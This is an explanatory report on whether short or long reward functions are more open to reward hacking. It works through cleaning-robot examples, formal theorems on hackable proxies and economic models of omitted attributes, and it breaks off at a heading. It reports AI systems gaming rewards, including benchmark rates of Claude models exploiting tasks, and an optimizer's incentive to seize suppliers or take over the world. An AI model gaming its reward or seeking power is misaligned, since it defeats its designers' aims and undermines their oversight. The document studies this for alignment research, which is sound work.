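# Whether simpler reward functions are less or more exploitable than complex ones

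## What "simple" and "exploitable" mean for a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores its behaviour, and training adjusts the system so that the score tends to rise. Engineers have long used it for robots and game-playing programs, and since 2022 AI companies have used it at scale on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A reward function rarely captures everything its designer wants, so a system that pursues it hard enough may score well while doing the job badly. Researchers disagree about whether a simpler reward function makes this more or less likely. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because writers use "simple" and "exploitable" to mean different things.

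*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. For this robot, it is just a list of the rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, from cleaning nothing to cleaning everything. If the reward function gives 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets 4. Policies can also involve chance. If the robot always cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the kitchen, it gets 1 on some days and 4 on others. The average, 2.5, is that policy's expected return, and training searches for policies with a high expected return.

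The true reward captures everything the owner cares about. Usually nobody can write it down, so training uses a proxy reward instead. Suppose the owner values the three rooms equally, at 1 each, but programs a proxy that gives 1 for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms. The robot's battery lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the bedroom and kitchen together. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen earns a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 0. Training makes it clean the attic instead, which raises the proxy reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 1. Raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward is called reward hacking, and the robot doesn't need to be cunning to do it.

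The underlying problem is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. Ordinarily, the more bleach the robot uses, the more cleaning it has done. But if its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

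*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates loopholes caused by a faulty reward function from those where the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a glitch, for example if dirt in a simulated house vanished whenever the robot pushed it against a wall. Designers usually fix the first kind by revising the reward and the second by repairing the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. A debate about the reward's complexity therefore covers only some of the ways training goes wrong.

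### Senses of "simple"

The most obvious measure of simplicity is the number of terms. A term is a separately scored component of a reward, which designers usually multiply by a weight and add to the others. The attic-only reward has one term. Adding the bedroom, the kitchen and a penalty for broken crockery would give it four.

Counting adjustable parameters gives a different ranking. The four-term reward has four adjustable weights. A reward model is a reward function that a computer learns from data, usually from human choices between pairs of outputs. It is typically a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, but because it returns a single number, it would be as simple as the attic-only reward if we counted only terms.

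Other writers care most about whether a person can understand the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats the search for what it calls explicable rewards as an optimization problem with two criteria. The reward should be sparse, meaning it is zero in most situations, and informative, meaning it helps the system learn. These criteria conflict, since a robot that earns nothing until the whole house is clean gets little information about how to begin.

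A reward can also be simple because it draws few distinctions between outcomes, with pass or fail as the extreme case. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses what happens when a language model earns reward only for a correct final answer. Many solutions, whether concise or rambling, earn the same reward, so the reward gives training no basis for choosing among them. Adding a very small bonus for tidy formatting, or a small penalty for length, breaks the tie, and behaviour can then change abruptly to the favoured style rather than gradually.

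Finally, reward functions differ in how they combine their parts. A spotless attic can make up for a filthy kitchen if the robot's score is the sum of its scores for the three rooms, but not if it is the minimum. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe that practitioners who must balance helpfulness, accuracy and brevity typically use a fixed weighted sum. They also describe work by Cheng and colleagues on reward models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Adding up the rewards of the steps was a primary cause of hacking, and using the minimum of the future rewards instead reduced it substantially, even though the minimum has no more terms or parameters than the sum.

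These properties come apart in ordinary cases, as the following examples show.

| Reward function | Terms | Adjustable parameters | Can a person read it? | Distinctions | How the parts combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a clean attic, otherwise 0 | One | None | Yes | Two outcomes | Nothing to combine |
| Pass or fail on 3,000 software tests | One verdict from 3,000 checks | None | Each test, but hardly the whole | Two outcomes | Every test must pass |
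| Weighted sum of 14 scores from a large language model | 14 | 14, plus those of the language model | The formula, but not the scores | Very many | Sum |
| Neural reward model | One | Often billions | No | Very many | Inside the network |

The test suite is about as coarse as a reward can be, but it may contain thousands of checks, each of which could be wrong. The 14-weight formula is short, but it inherits any errors in the language model's scores. Even the attic reward has a hidden part, the camera or other device that establishes whether the attic is clean. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for not seeing any mess might close its eyes. Anyone who claims that "simple rewards are safer" has to specify whether the camera counts as part of the reward.

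### Senses of "exploitable"

In its weakest sense, "exploitable" means that a loophole exists somewhere. Skalse and colleagues formalize this by calling two reward functions a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the expected return of one and lowers that of the other. They concede that this definition is "arguably too strict". It covers harmless cases, because it also counts changes that lower the proxy reward and raise the true one. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle neglect the dishes and solve climate change. That possibility makes the pair hackable, though no one needs to worry that training will find such a policy. Showing that a pair is unhackable does rule out reward hacking, but hacking may never occur even if the pair is hackable.

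Knowing that a loophole exists also isn't enough to tell how much true reward is lost by exploiting it. In the attic example, the owner loses one unit of true reward, getting 1 instead of 2. If the kitchen were worth 10 to the owner, the same proxy and behaviour would lose ten units, giving 1 instead of 11. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a threshold of harm into their definition. They start from a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The two may diverge by any amount elsewhere. The proxy is hackable if optimizing it yields less true reward than the base policy does. In their traffic example, a policy that keeps cars waiting on an on-ramp for arbitrarily long counts as reward hacking because typical human driving achieves a higher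 true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

A harmful loophole may still be hard to find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often language models that use software tools cheat, proposes that they do so when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution, given how the system searches. The test made the honest work harder, with more steps, larger data and tighter budgets, but left the available exploits unchanged. Exploit rates rose for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0 to 1.2% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 from 0.6 to 3.4%. The rates are low, but they rose without any new openings to exploit. In this sense exploitability depends on the task and the system as well as the reward, so a reward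 that has held up on easy problems may still be exploited on harder ones.

A change to the reward can make it more exploitable in one sense and less exploitable in another. Suppose the owner adds a penalty for broken crockery and uses a microphone to detect it. The robot can now avoid the penalty by breaking plates quietly, a trick that had no use before. Yet the owner may lose fewer plates than without the penalty. The penalty therefore makes the reward more exploitable if we count loopholes, but may make it less exploitable if we count broken plates.

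### The two positions

The case for short reward functions is that a system can game any term that earns it reward. Yang and colleagues make this argument about shaping, the practice of adding rewards for intermediate signs of progress. They write that each added component "introduces a new surface that the policy can potentially exploit", and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. For example, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A language model rewarded for appearing rigorous may learn to scatter logical connectives through its text without doing the reasoning. Terms also interact, so a designer with four terms has six pairs to check for bad trade-offs, and a designer with twenty has 190.

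Supporters of short rewards can also argue that people can foresee what a short reward will lead to. Anyone who reads the attic-only reward can predict, before the robot is switched on, that it will neglect the kitchen. A reward that specifies only the result also leaves the system free to find methods its designers would never have thought to encourage. Yang and colleagues cite Move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, which they think arose because the reward did not prescribe how to play.

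The opposing view is that omitting something from the reward does not protect it. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others, and the system may then cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on its task. If the robot is rewarded for speed but not for leaving doors intact, it will break down the bedroom door to reach the attic a second sooner. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as compression. People want many things at once, and a reward reduces them to one number, so very different behaviours, such as giving a valid proof and fabricating an argument, may receive the same score. Optimization then favours whichever is easier to produce. On this view, even a reward that a program computes by checking answers, which many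 people assume to be robust, has a gap because it ignores how the model reached the answer. Yang and colleagues, though sympathetic to sparse rewards, accept that these can leave a model right for the wrong reasons.

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that once systems leave artificial settings such as the Go board, there is very little chance that people can specify their objectives completely and correctly. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude from their mathematical results that a reward for a narrow task will form a hackable pair with the broad human values it stands in for. These arguments show more convincingly that short rewards are dangerous than that long ones are safe, so it does not follow that designers should write longer rewards. Russell instead wants machines that remain uncertain about the true objective, and Skalse and colleagues suspect that encoding broad values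 in a reward may be intractable.

Some of the dispute arises because the two sides favour different examples. In chess and Go, winning is close to everything the designer wants, so the true reward is short and an extra term can only distort it. Housework has no similarly short true reward. If the owner of the attic robot adds a term for the kitchen, measured by the amount of dirt collected, the robot stops neglecting the kitchen, but it may also start tipping dirt onto the kitchen floor to collect it again. Whether the owner is better off depends on how much harm the neglect was doing, how good the new measurement is and how hard training searches for high reward, none of which can be judged from the length of the reward.

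### An early source of both positions

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on accidents in machine learning, already contained both lines of thought. It makes arguments and proposes experiments but doesn't measure how a reward's complexity affects hacking. It also separates two problems that this report's definition of reward hacking combines. "Negative side effects" arise when the objective ignores part of the environment, as when a robot knocks over a vase while crossing a room. "Reward hacking", in the paper's narrower sense, means an easy solution that satisfies the letter of the objective, as when a cleaning robot closes its eyes so that it sees no mess. People thinking of side effects will want to add terms to the reward, while people thinking of this narrower kind of hacking will distrust the measurements it already contains.

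The paper gives two warnings about complicated reward functions. First, sophisticated reward functions will have to refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks may have to learn, and inputs crafted to fool a network can also fool a learned reward. Second, a learned reward that depends on many variables may have absurdly high values in some direction that no one has examined. The paper later predicts that hacking will get worse as designers adopt "more complicated reward functions" and as systems pursue their tasks over longer periods. Because that sentence mentions both changes together and gives no separate argument about the reward, it is weak support for the view that a reward function's length alone is the danger.

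In a nearby passage, Amodei and colleagues compare reward hacks to software bugs, which become much more probable as a program grows more complex. They attribute the higher probability of a hack to "the complexity of the agent and its available strategies", rather than to the length of the reward function. In their example, a player can, in principle, run arbitrary computer code from inside the video game Super Mario, which gives the player more strategies without changing the game's scoring rule. The comparison thus implies that any fixed reward, short or long, becomes easier to exploit as systems grow more capable, but not whether short rewards are easier to exploit than long ones.

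Amodei and colleagues also suggest, however, that a combination of several rewards "may be more difficult to hack and more robust", and they mention averaging them or taking the minimum. This favours a particular sort of complexity, in which the rewards are different physical implementations of one function or different proxies for one informal goal. An example would be three separate checks on whether the attic is clean, whereas critics of short rewards would ask for new terms covering the bedroom and the kitchen. Extra checks make it harder to fake a clean attic but do nothing for the other rooms. They also help only to the extent that they fail independently, and Amodei and colleagues note that some bad behaviour may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. For example, if three cameras watched the attic, the robot could blind them all by switching off the light.

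## Theorems on when a simplified reward is safe to optimize

Skalse and colleagues asked when mathematics can guarantee that a simplified reward function will never reward a system for making things worse. They found that it almost never can if policies may involve chance. Their proof applies to proxy rewards of any length, so it doesn't show whether shorter ones are safer. Later work measures how much true reward a system can lose by optimizing a proxy. This measure distinguishes better proxies from worse ones, but not by their length.

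### Visit counts and the definitions

The results rest on a way of rewriting expected return. Take an environment with finitely many states, meaning situations the system can be in, and finitely many actions. For every state s and action a, a policy has a visit count F(s, a). This is the number of times, on average, that the policy takes action a in state s, usually with later visits counting for less. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the policy's expected return is

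J = the sum, over all states s and actions a, of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

Expected return is therefore linear in the visit counts. If one policy's visit counts are halfway between those of two others, its expected return is also halfway between theirs, for any reward function.

The only visit counts that matter for the cleaning robot are the probabilities that it cleans the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. These three probabilities place each policy at a point in a cube, with the eight deterministic policies at the corners. A reward function lists the reward for cleaning each room in the same order, so (1, 1, 0) gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This list defines a direction in the cube, and expected return increases as the policy moves in that direction.

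Let J1 and J2 be the expected returns under two reward functions R1 and R2. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′), and otherwise it is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way, as (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) do. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same expected return, as with (0, 0, 0). Equivalent rewards are always unhackable, and so is any pair that includes a trivial reward, because changing the policy never changes the trivial reward's return. Neither case helps a designer who wants a reward that is simpler than the true one but still guides the robot's behavior.

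Skalse and colleagues also give "simplification" an exact meaning. R2 is a simplification of R1 if it meets three conditions:

- where R1 ranks one policy strictly above another, R2 never ranks them the other way round;
- where R1 scores two policies equally, so does R2;
- R2 scores at least one pair of policies equally that R1 does not.

A simplification can thus rank equally some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it cannot change the order in any other way. Every simplification is unhackable, but not every unhackable proxy is a simplification, because an unhackable proxy may rank one policy above another when the true reward ranks them equally. All these definitions are relative to a set of policies, and the results depend heavily on the choice of set.

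### A robot that never acts at random

Suppose first that the robot never tosses coins, so only the corners of the cube count. The owner values the rooms equally, at (1, 1, 1), but leaves the kitchen out of the proxy, which becomes (1, 1, 0). This pair is unhackable. The proxy return can rise only in whole units, each worth one room to the owner, and the robot can give up at most the kitchen in exchange, so the owner's return cannot fall. If the owner also leaves out the bedroom, the proxy becomes (1, 0, 0), which rewards only the attic and is hackable.

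Even the safe proxy in this example, (1, 1, 0), is not a simplification in the formal sense, because it breaks a tie in the true reward. Cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen both earn 1 under the true reward, but they earn 1 and 0 under the proxy.

A designer might instead keep all three rooms and round off their weights. With a true reward of (1, 1.5, 2) and a proxy of (1, 1, 1), the pair is unhackable. The proxy is also a formal simplification, since the eight policies all have different true returns and the proxy only ties policies that are adjacent in the true ranking, without reversing any. If the true value of the kitchen rises from 2 to 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the kitchen alone is truly worth 3 and cleaning the attic and bedroom is worth 2.5, but the proxy scores them 1 and 2.

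As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that omissions are harmless as long as everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any single thing that remains. They found no simple rule that covers every case. For this robot, the proxy is hackable exactly when it ranks some two sets of rooms in strictly the opposite order from the true reward, so a designer has to check the sets.

Ties matter because people often simplify in steps. A true reward of (1, 1.5, 3) can be rounded to (1, 1, 2) without reversing any preference, and (1, 1, 2) can then be rounded to (1, 1, 1), again without reversing any. Yet (1, 1, 1) is hackable against the original, as the previous example showed. The middle reward gives the kitchen alone the same score as the attic and bedroom together, 2. The second rounding breaks that tie in favour of the attic and bedroom, whereas the original reward favours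 the kitchen. The formal definition of simplification forbids breaking ties, so the last reward in a chain of simplifications is still unhackable against the first, which might not be true if each step were only unhackable.

### Policies that involve chance

Most of this safety disappears when the robot can act randomly. Suppose the true reward is again (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0). A robot that cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability 0.6, and otherwise cleans nothing, has a proxy return of 0.6 and a true return of 0.6. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the pair is hackable. Without randomness, any proxy gain was large enough to make up for a neglected kitchen, but a robot that acts randomly can make proxy gains that are too small to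 do so.

Rounded weights fail similarly. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the simplified reward is (1, 1, 1). Under the simplified reward, cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 and cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.9 scores 0.9. Under the true reward, the same two options score 1 and 1.8, so optimizing the simplified reward selects the worse one.

A proxy reward that draws few distinctions can also rank policies wrongly, even if it never ranks two positions in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward shaped like a bell curve and a proxy shaped like a step, which looks like a coarse version of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that three positions have true rewards of 10, 4 and 0, and that the proxy gives the first two a pass (1) and the third a fail (0). A robot in the middle position can stay there, which earns a true reward of 4 and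 a proxy reward of 1, or toss a coin to choose which of the other two to move to, which earns an average true reward of 5 and an average proxy reward of 0.5. The proxy therefore favors staying, although the coin toss has the higher average true reward.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that such failures are unavoidable. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it. On any such set, two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. A non-trivial proxy therefore either ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or is hackable. Formal simplifications are unhackable but not equivalent to the original reward, so no non-trivial simplification exists on such a set.

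*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the paper by one of its authors, explains why with an argument for policies that may depend on the past. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. For the robot with proxy (1, 1, 0), these are cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. Choosing between them with a weighted coin can produce any expected return from the lowest to the highest under each reward.

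Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1, the same as cleaning everything with probability 1/3, but a proxy return of 0, the same as cleaning everything with probability 0. Any probability between these two gives a hackable pair. For example, cleaning everything with probability 1/6 has a proxy return of 1/3, which is more than the kitchen's 0, and a true return of 1/2, which is less than the kitchen's 1. The same construction works whenever a policy's matching probability differs between the true reward and the proxy. An unhackable proxy must therefore give every policy the same matching probability as the true reward does, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

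The argument doesn't carry over directly to policies that look only at the current state. In a hallway, a coin toss between "always go left" and "always go right" means choosing a direction once and sticking to it, but a policy that can't remember the toss would have to toss again at every step and would wander back and forth. Skalse and colleagues prove the general theorem geometrically. Around any point inside the cube, the policies with the same true return as that point form a flat sheet, and the policies with the same proxy return form another. If the sheets cross, they cut the surrounding space into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy return is higher than at that point and the true return is lower, so any policy there forms a hackable pair with the policy at that point. There is no such wedge only if the sheets coincide. The two rewards then point either in opposite directions, which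 is hackable, or in the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

The theorem needs only a small open set because returns are linear in the visit counts, so agreement in a tiny region extends to the whole set. The cube is a simple example of the general case, which may involve thousands of visit counts. Part of the proof shows that varying the action probabilities can move these counts in every relevant direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about errors in a system's model of its environment, proves the same theorem differently, by comparing the directions in policy space in which the two returns increase.

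Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when a proxy only has to be reliable among policies that already score well. One might propose this restriction because training might never visit most other policies. But the policies within any fixed margin of the best possible return contain an open set, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to policies that are nearly deterministic, and to all policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy.

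For example, the maximum return under the proxy (1, 1, 0) is 2. A robot that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 95% of the time, has a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. If it instead always cleans the bedroom but stops cleaning the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 2 and its true return falls to 2. Both policies are nearly optimal under the proxy, but the second cleans almost one fewer room on average.

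### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 1 does not apply to the corners of the cube because each corner has no other policies near it. Theorem 2 generalizes this to any finite set of policies. For any such set and any reward function, there is a non-trivial second reward that is unhackable against the first but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the first reward into its opposite. Along the way, some pair of policies must reverse order, and the two must tie before they do. At the first tie, no pair has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is unhackable against the original but no longer equivalent to it. The remaining step is to choose a path along which the reward never becomes trivial.

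As published in 2022, the theorem required only that the set contain at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for instance, every non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so any two such rewards either agree, which makes them equivalent, or disagree, which makes them hackable. The same happens with any number of policies whose visit counts lie on a line, because a linear function can only rise, fall or stay flat along it. The 2026 paper calls the omission a "minor oversight", and the rest of the original proof stands once the condition is added.

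A more serious limit is that the finite result offers little practical help to someone who wants a much shorter reward. According to the authors' later summary, the result holds essentially because a slight change to the original reward can produce another that is almost the same on the given policies. Training also usually adjusts probabilities continuously, so Theorem 1 applies again.

Theorem 3 gives the condition for a non-trivial simplification to exist on a finite set of policies. Policies with equal returns under the true reward form a group. The differences in visit counts between policies in the same group, pooled across all groups, span some number of independent directions. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when this number is at least two smaller than the number of independent directions spanned by the differences in visit counts among all the policies.

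The robot's eight corner policies differ in three directions, so a non-trivial simplification exists only if the tied policies differ in at most one. Under (1, 1.5, 2) there are no ties, and (1, 1, 1) is a simplification. Under (1, 1, 1) the three single-room policies tie, and their differences already span two directions, so this reward has no non-trivial simplification. To preserve the ties, a proxy would have to give all three rooms the same number, which reproduces the original order, reverses it or makes everything equal. Rewards that already treat many different policies alike have no non-trivial simplification.

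The condition as stated here differs slightly from the printed one. It counts independent differences between visit-count vectors, while the printed one counts independent vectors in the whole set, which gives a total one too high. The paper's own example of an environment with two states and two actions shows the error. The visit counts of its four deterministic policies are three independent vectors but differ in only two directions. Once two of the policies tie, the printed condition implies that a further non-trivial simplification exists, but the paper's computer search found none. A corollary has the same problem. According to it, any two policies with different returns have a non-trivial simplification, but the only way to simplify two policies is to make them equal. Neither paper mentions the error, which doesn't affect Theorem 1.

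The two-state example also shows that, even with only four policies, a designer can't always write a reward that ignores whichever distinctions they choose. Of the 24 strict orders of these policies, only 12 correspond to any reward function. In each of the 12, a reward can make two neighbouring policies tie, though not every neighbouring pair, and a second tie makes all four policies equal.

### What the theorems imply about short and long rewards

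Skalse and colleagues warn, based on Theorem 1, that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable against broad human values. They doubt that anyone can write those values into a reward, so they suggest looking at alternatives to reward optimization, such as imitation learning and separate constraints on behaviour.

Theorem 1 applies to long rewards as well as short ones. Even a reward with ten thousand terms that encodes broad values almost perfectly is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same applies to learned reward models, which the authors say are "almost certainly hackable". The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that removing terms makes a reward safer, or that adding them does unless they make the ranking exact.

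Comparing imperfect proxies requires knowing how much true reward the system can lose while its proxy reward rises. The figures below don't appear in the papers but follow from the papers' definitions by simple arithmetic. They assume that the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and that the robot may act at random. All four proxies are hackable.

| Proxy | Rooms rewarded | Hackable without chance? | Limit on the true loss during a proxy gain | Angle to the true reward |
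|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.99) | Three | No | 0.01 | 0.3° |
| (1, 1, 0) | Two | No | 1 | 35° |
| (2, 1, 0.1) | Three | Yes | 1.45 | 37° |
| (1, 0, 0) | One | Yes | 2 | 55° |

The loss can get arbitrarily close to the limit but never reach it. Under (1, 1, 0), for example, the robot can go from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, once in a hundred days. Its proxy return rises from 0 to 0.01, while its true return falls from 1 to 0.01. Under (1, 1, 0.99), the proxy reward for the kitchen is only 0.01 too low, so a robot that cleans the kitchen less must make up nearly all of the lost return in other rooms before its proxy return can rise.

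In three of the four rows, proxies that cover more rooms have a smaller loss, which supports the critics of short rewards. The exception is the third row, where the proxy (2, 1, 0.1) includes every room but weights them badly, and can lead to a larger loss than the proxy that omits the kitchen. If a robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen switches to cleaning only the attic, and does so slightly more than 55% of the time, its proxy return rises while its true return falls from 2 to about 0.55. An extra term reduces the possible loss when its weight is roughly right, so the number of terms alone doesn't determine the loss.

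The angles in the last column hint at what does. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proved a general version. They first standardize the two rewards, because comparing raw values can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the values but not how policies rank, while a very small reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Standardizing removes differences in scale, along with certain additions to a reward that never affect the order of policies. They then measure the distance d between the standardized rewards.

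Suppose the proxy ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1. The true reward lost by moving from π1 to π2 is then at most

U × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant, which some pair of policies always reaches. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The number of terms appears in neither bound. A long reward can be at distance zero from a short one if the additional terms leave the order of policies unchanged, and two rewards of equal length can be far apart.

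In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimizing one reward instead of the other, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't calculate the distance exactly, so the result explains what makes a proxy safer but doesn't provide a test for a newly written reward. The result also concerns the worst case over all policies. The actual loss when a designer leaves out an attribute depends on what that attribute competes with for resources, which economic models can address.

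### From hackable to hacked

The definition of hackability treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also counts harmless cases such as the dishwashing robot that could solve climate change. But Skalse and colleagues worry about simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, because these may turn up early in training. The designer sees both returns improve from there, comes to trust the proxy, and keeps optimizing after the true return has begun to fall. They suggest two weaker definitions for future work, one that ignores small true losses and another that accounts for how likely training is to encounter each policy. Their results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on what happens at the current step.

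Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy makes the true return fall. In small simulated environments, including grids, trees and networks of randomly connected states, they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a range of proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and tracked the true return. In 19.3% of the experiments, it ended below its earlier peak. Blending in a random reward almost always changes the order of some policies, so by Theorem 1 the great majority of these proxies must have been hackable, yet about four in five experiments showed no drop. This confirms that optimizing a hackable proxy often doesn't reduce the true return, but random rewards in toy environments are weak evidence of how often rewards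 written by people will fail.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Training moves a policy roughly in the direction in which the proxy return rises fastest. As long as the policy is free to move that way, and the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both returns rise. Eventually the policy reaches a limit on what is possible in the environment and has to move along it. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true one. Each further limit changes the direction again and may make the true return fall, and the risk is greater when the angle between the rewards is wide.

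Suppose the robot with the limited battery, which can clean either the attic or the other two rooms, optimizes a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic. It begins by cleaning each room with probability 0.3, for a true return of 0.9. At first it has battery to spare, so it can clean the attic more often without neglecting the other rooms. When it cleans the attic with probability 0.7, the true return reaches 1.3 and the battery is fully used. After that, cleaning the attic more often means cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen less often, so the true return falls from 1.3 to 1 as the proxy return rises from 0.7 to 1. Without the battery limit, optimizing the same proxy would not have lowered the true return.

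This picture leads to a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can't lower the true return as long as the proxy return rises, per unit of distance the policy moves, at no less than sin θ times its maximum rate. In the battery example the angle is 55 degrees, so the threshold is 0.82 of the maximum rate. The proxy return rises at the full rate until the battery runs out and at only 0.58 of that rate afterwards, so under the rule, training stops at the peak of 1.3.

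In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return. But because it allows for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, it often stopped optimization too soon, and on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee fails and the true return may drop as far as it would have without the rule.

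## Models of what happens to whatever the reward leaves out

The robot with the limited battery neglected the bedroom and kitchen because cleaning the attic used up the power. Several economic models are based on this kind of competition for resources, and they provide the strongest formal argument that short rewards are more exploitable than long ones. If an attribute of the world takes resources to maintain and the reward omits it, an optimizer gets more reward by letting it decline and using those resources for what the reward includes.

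Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives an informal version of the argument. If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compares this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is likely when the system maximizes something, but less obvious when it aims for an ordinary value. Its example is an AI that makes widgets. An efficient factory makes 15, while taking over the world would make 10⁶⁰. An AI that maximizes widgets benefits from taking over the world, but one with a target of 15 seems to need only the factory. The post then finds a problem with this. If v is the number of widgets and the reward is −(v − 15)²,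 the expected reward is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

Suppose the factory averages exactly 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2. Its average reward is −4, so the AI can still gain by making output steadier, for example by building spare capacity or seizing control of its suppliers. A modest target leaves much less to gain, at most 4 in this case, but doesn't remove the incentive.

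### A reward that covers only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the argument into theorems. In their model, the world has L attributes and people want more of each, so the true reward, called utility, increases with every attribute. The proxy reward increases with only J of them, where J is less than L, and doesn't depend on the rest. A resource constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and increasing any attribute uses more of the resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot may take any path through the possible states, as long as its proxy reward approaches the maximum.

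Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the robot settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were higher, lowering it slightly would free part of the budget without changing the proxy reward. The robot could then raise the proxy reward by using the freed budget to increase a rewarded attribute, so the original state could not have been the proxy's optimum.

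The proxy in this proof measures the rewarded attributes perfectly, so the robot doesn't fool any sensor. It neglects the other attributes only because the reward omits them. The proof assumes that the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones for resources and that the robot optimizes the proxy fully.

Leaving an attribute out of the reward isn't always harmful. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. The true reward is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. Optimizing the proxy pushes x to its minimum, but this also maximizes the true reward, because a unit of y adds twice as much to it as a unit of x.

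### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The true reward is A + B + C + D. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, A² + B² + C² + D² can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only A + B.

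Suppose that all floors are zero and that the site starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. The true reward is 16, and the whole budget is in use. If the system lowers C and D (diversity and well-being) at the same rate to raise A and B (revenue and engagement), all four attributes reach 5. The true reward is then 20, the highest possible. But the proxy reward is only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until A and B are 7.07 and C and D are 0. Both rewards are then 14.1, so the true reward is lower than at the start. In the paper's own simulation, the true reward also rises and then falls, and it ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers reward.

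A proxy that adds up J of the four attributes brings each of those J attributes to 10/√J, so the true reward is 10√J. This is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. These figures don't appear in the paper but follow from its formulas. Each added term raises the true reward in this example, and a three-term reward would leave the site better off than it was at the start.

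### Attributes that can fall much further

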